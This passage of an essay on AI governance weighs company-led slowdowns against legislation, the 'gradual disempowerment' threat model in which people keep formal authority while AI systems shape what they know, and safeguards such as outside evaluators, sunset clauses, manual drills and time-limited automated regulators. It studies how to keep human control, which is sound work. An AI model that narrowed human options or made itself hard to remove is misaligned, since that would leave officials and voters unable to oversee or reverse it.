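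Both companies concede that voluntary limits are weak. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused training of its most capable models in September at a "real competitive cost" and does not know whether its rivals meet comparable standards. Amodei describes Anthropic's steps as experiments, not permanent commitments, and argues that one company that ignored the rules could endanger the public. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 percent that day, so investors did not immediately punish the delay, but shares move for many reasons.

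Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman, replied that "laws are better" than blog posts. He and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban superintelligent AI permanently, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026). In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger thezvi objects that a company that races to set a good example also leads its rivals to race.

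These companies know more about their unreleased models than any legislator does, which is a reason to ask for their evidence and their ideas on how to measure capability, but a weaker reason to let them decide how much risk everyone else should bear. Altman himself wrote that society will have to decide how much smarter than people AI should become. Amodei's plan to have a public agency set the thresholds fits that principle better than an agreement among companies, provided the agency has access to internal information from the companies it regulates.

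### When people keep the title but lose the decision

Settling who has authority may achieve little if holding it no longer gives people control. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that people could lose control of their institutions without any machine seizing power. Companies, governments and cultures serve people partly because they need them as workers, taxpayers, soldiers and audiences. As AI takes over more of the work, institutions have less reason to serve people. Voters and directors keep their formal powers but have less influence over what institutions do. Losses of control in one area can also spread to others, for example when companies use wealth from AI to influence the laws meant to restrain them.

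People in the strategic layer keep their legal authority, while faster systems determine what they know and which options they see. Amodei's statement unintentionally illustrates this. He wrote that the Pentagon makes the military decisions, but he also listed operational planning, simulation and intelligence analysis among Claude's uses there. Nobody in the dispute objected to those uses, although they affect what a commander knows before deciding.

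The argument is a prediction about the effect of incentives over decades, and there is little direct evidence. Countries that depend on oil revenue are a rough parallel. Their governments need less tax from citizens and often give them less say, but Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil and remained one. Strong institutions may therefore survive when a government depends less on its citizens in one way. However, Norway's government still needed its people to staff its ministries and its army, and AI could reduce that dependence too.

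One possible safeguard is to have independent advisers check the facts. Amodei proposes that outside evaluators work inside AI companies with access like an employee's, much as bank supervisors work inside banks. The Pentagon and outside cloud providers already test each Claude model without Anthropic's supervision. Advisers are much less useful if they rely on the same models as the people they advise, or if they can examine only the options those models produced.

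Putting an expiry date on a delegated power forces people to take it back or renew it deliberately. In 2001 Congress put expiry dates on 16 provisions of the Patriot Act, a surveillance law, and in 2006 it made 14 of them permanent. Renewal can easily become routine, so a better rule would require new evidence each time, such as an audit of the machine's decisions and an estimate of what people would have done instead.

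Reserved decisions, like those covered by the American and Chinese commitments on nuclear weapons, leave the final choice to a person but don't stop software from influencing the steps before it. A government worried about this could also have people choose the criteria software uses to rank options, and require officials to write down what they want before they see the software's list.

People can also rehearse doing the work without the machine. The Pentagon gave its units 180 days to remove Anthropic's products. CNBC reported that the military used Claude to support operations in the Iran war even after the talks had collapsed, according to Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). The 180-day deadline doesn't show how long removal takes, and replacing one model with another is easier than going back to manual work. But institutions, like drivers, need time to take over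 from a machine. If a ministry would need a year to start running a service by hand and the public could manage without that service for only a week, the minister has little practical power to switch the software off. A drill would reveal this problem before a crisis.

### AI that regulates on the public's behalf

All of these safeguards take time, and some researchers doubt that human institutions can keep up at all. *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Tan and colleagues, 2025) argues that democratic feedback and regulation take years or decades while technology changes rapidly. Rohde's Governance Twin would warn people so they could intervene. *Full-Stack Alignment* goes further and envisages "democratic agents" that negotiate limits on infrastructure in real time.

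Suppose a heatwave leaves a region short of electricity. An AI representative for the residents could bargain every few minutes with the software that runs data centres, factories and home batteries over who should use less. No council could meet that often. The representative would need to know what residents care about, and Edelman and colleagues think a ranking of preferences isn't enough. A ranking can record that one group puts free speech above content moderation and another the reverse, but not why. The researchers want models of people's values that include the reasons, so that software can apply the values to new cases and people can trace each decision to something they had endorsed. They describe this approach as still mostly theoretical, with few working examples.

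An automated regulator could close a loophole within hours, whereas a legislature might take two years. That speed is especially useful against companies whose own software looks for loopholes all day. But someone has to decide which values the regulator has learned correctly, and the engineers who built it may be best placed to judge. Residents who dislike the result can't vote the regulator out unless the law gives them a way to.

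Legislators could adopt only part of the proposal. They might let an automated regulator impose temporary restrictions within limits they had set, with each restriction lapsing after, say, 30 days unless a human official confirmed it. Where letting a restriction lapse would be dangerous, the law would need to require an official on duty with the power to confirm it in time. It would also need to limit the number of restrictions, or officials would end up approving them as carelessly as many programmers approve an AI agent's commands.

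### Legitimacy and competence

People might keep strategic decisions because they make them better than machines do. This reason weakens as machines improve, and competition may push people to hand over the decisions sooner, as Ngo argued against Drexler.

The argument from legitimacy holds that those who live under a decision should be able to choose, question and dismiss whoever makes it, regardless of who makes fewer mistakes. A patient may refuse an operation that the surgeon is right to recommend, and most people think the choice belongs to the patient. A country's choice of how much risk to accept from AI is similar, except that citizens also impose the risk on one another and on people abroad.

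Legitimacy is a limited argument for keeping strategic decisions with people. Company directors and generals already make many strategic decisions that nobody votes on. Parliaments have also handed interest rates to central banks because they expected better results, and few people call that illegitimate. The public can therefore delegate strategic decisions, even to a machine, if it can later change the machine's instructions or take the decisions back. Legitimacy also does not settle how much harm is worth accepting to keep people in control. If an automated health service would save a thousand more lives a year than one run by officials, voters should know that before they choose between them.

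To take a decision back from a machine, voters need evidence that it is failing, and officials need enough skill to manage without it. Independent evaluation and manual drills are therefore worth funding even when the machine outperforms the people who would replace it.

The distinction also helps to separate two questions in the Pentagon dispute. Whether a model can identify targets reliably is a question of competence. Anthropic and the Pentagon each hold part of the evidence, and an independent tester could examine both parts. Congress should decide whether the government may assemble a picture of every American's life from purchased records, however accurate the model becomes. A company may refuse to help with either, but that stops the government only until it finds another supplier.
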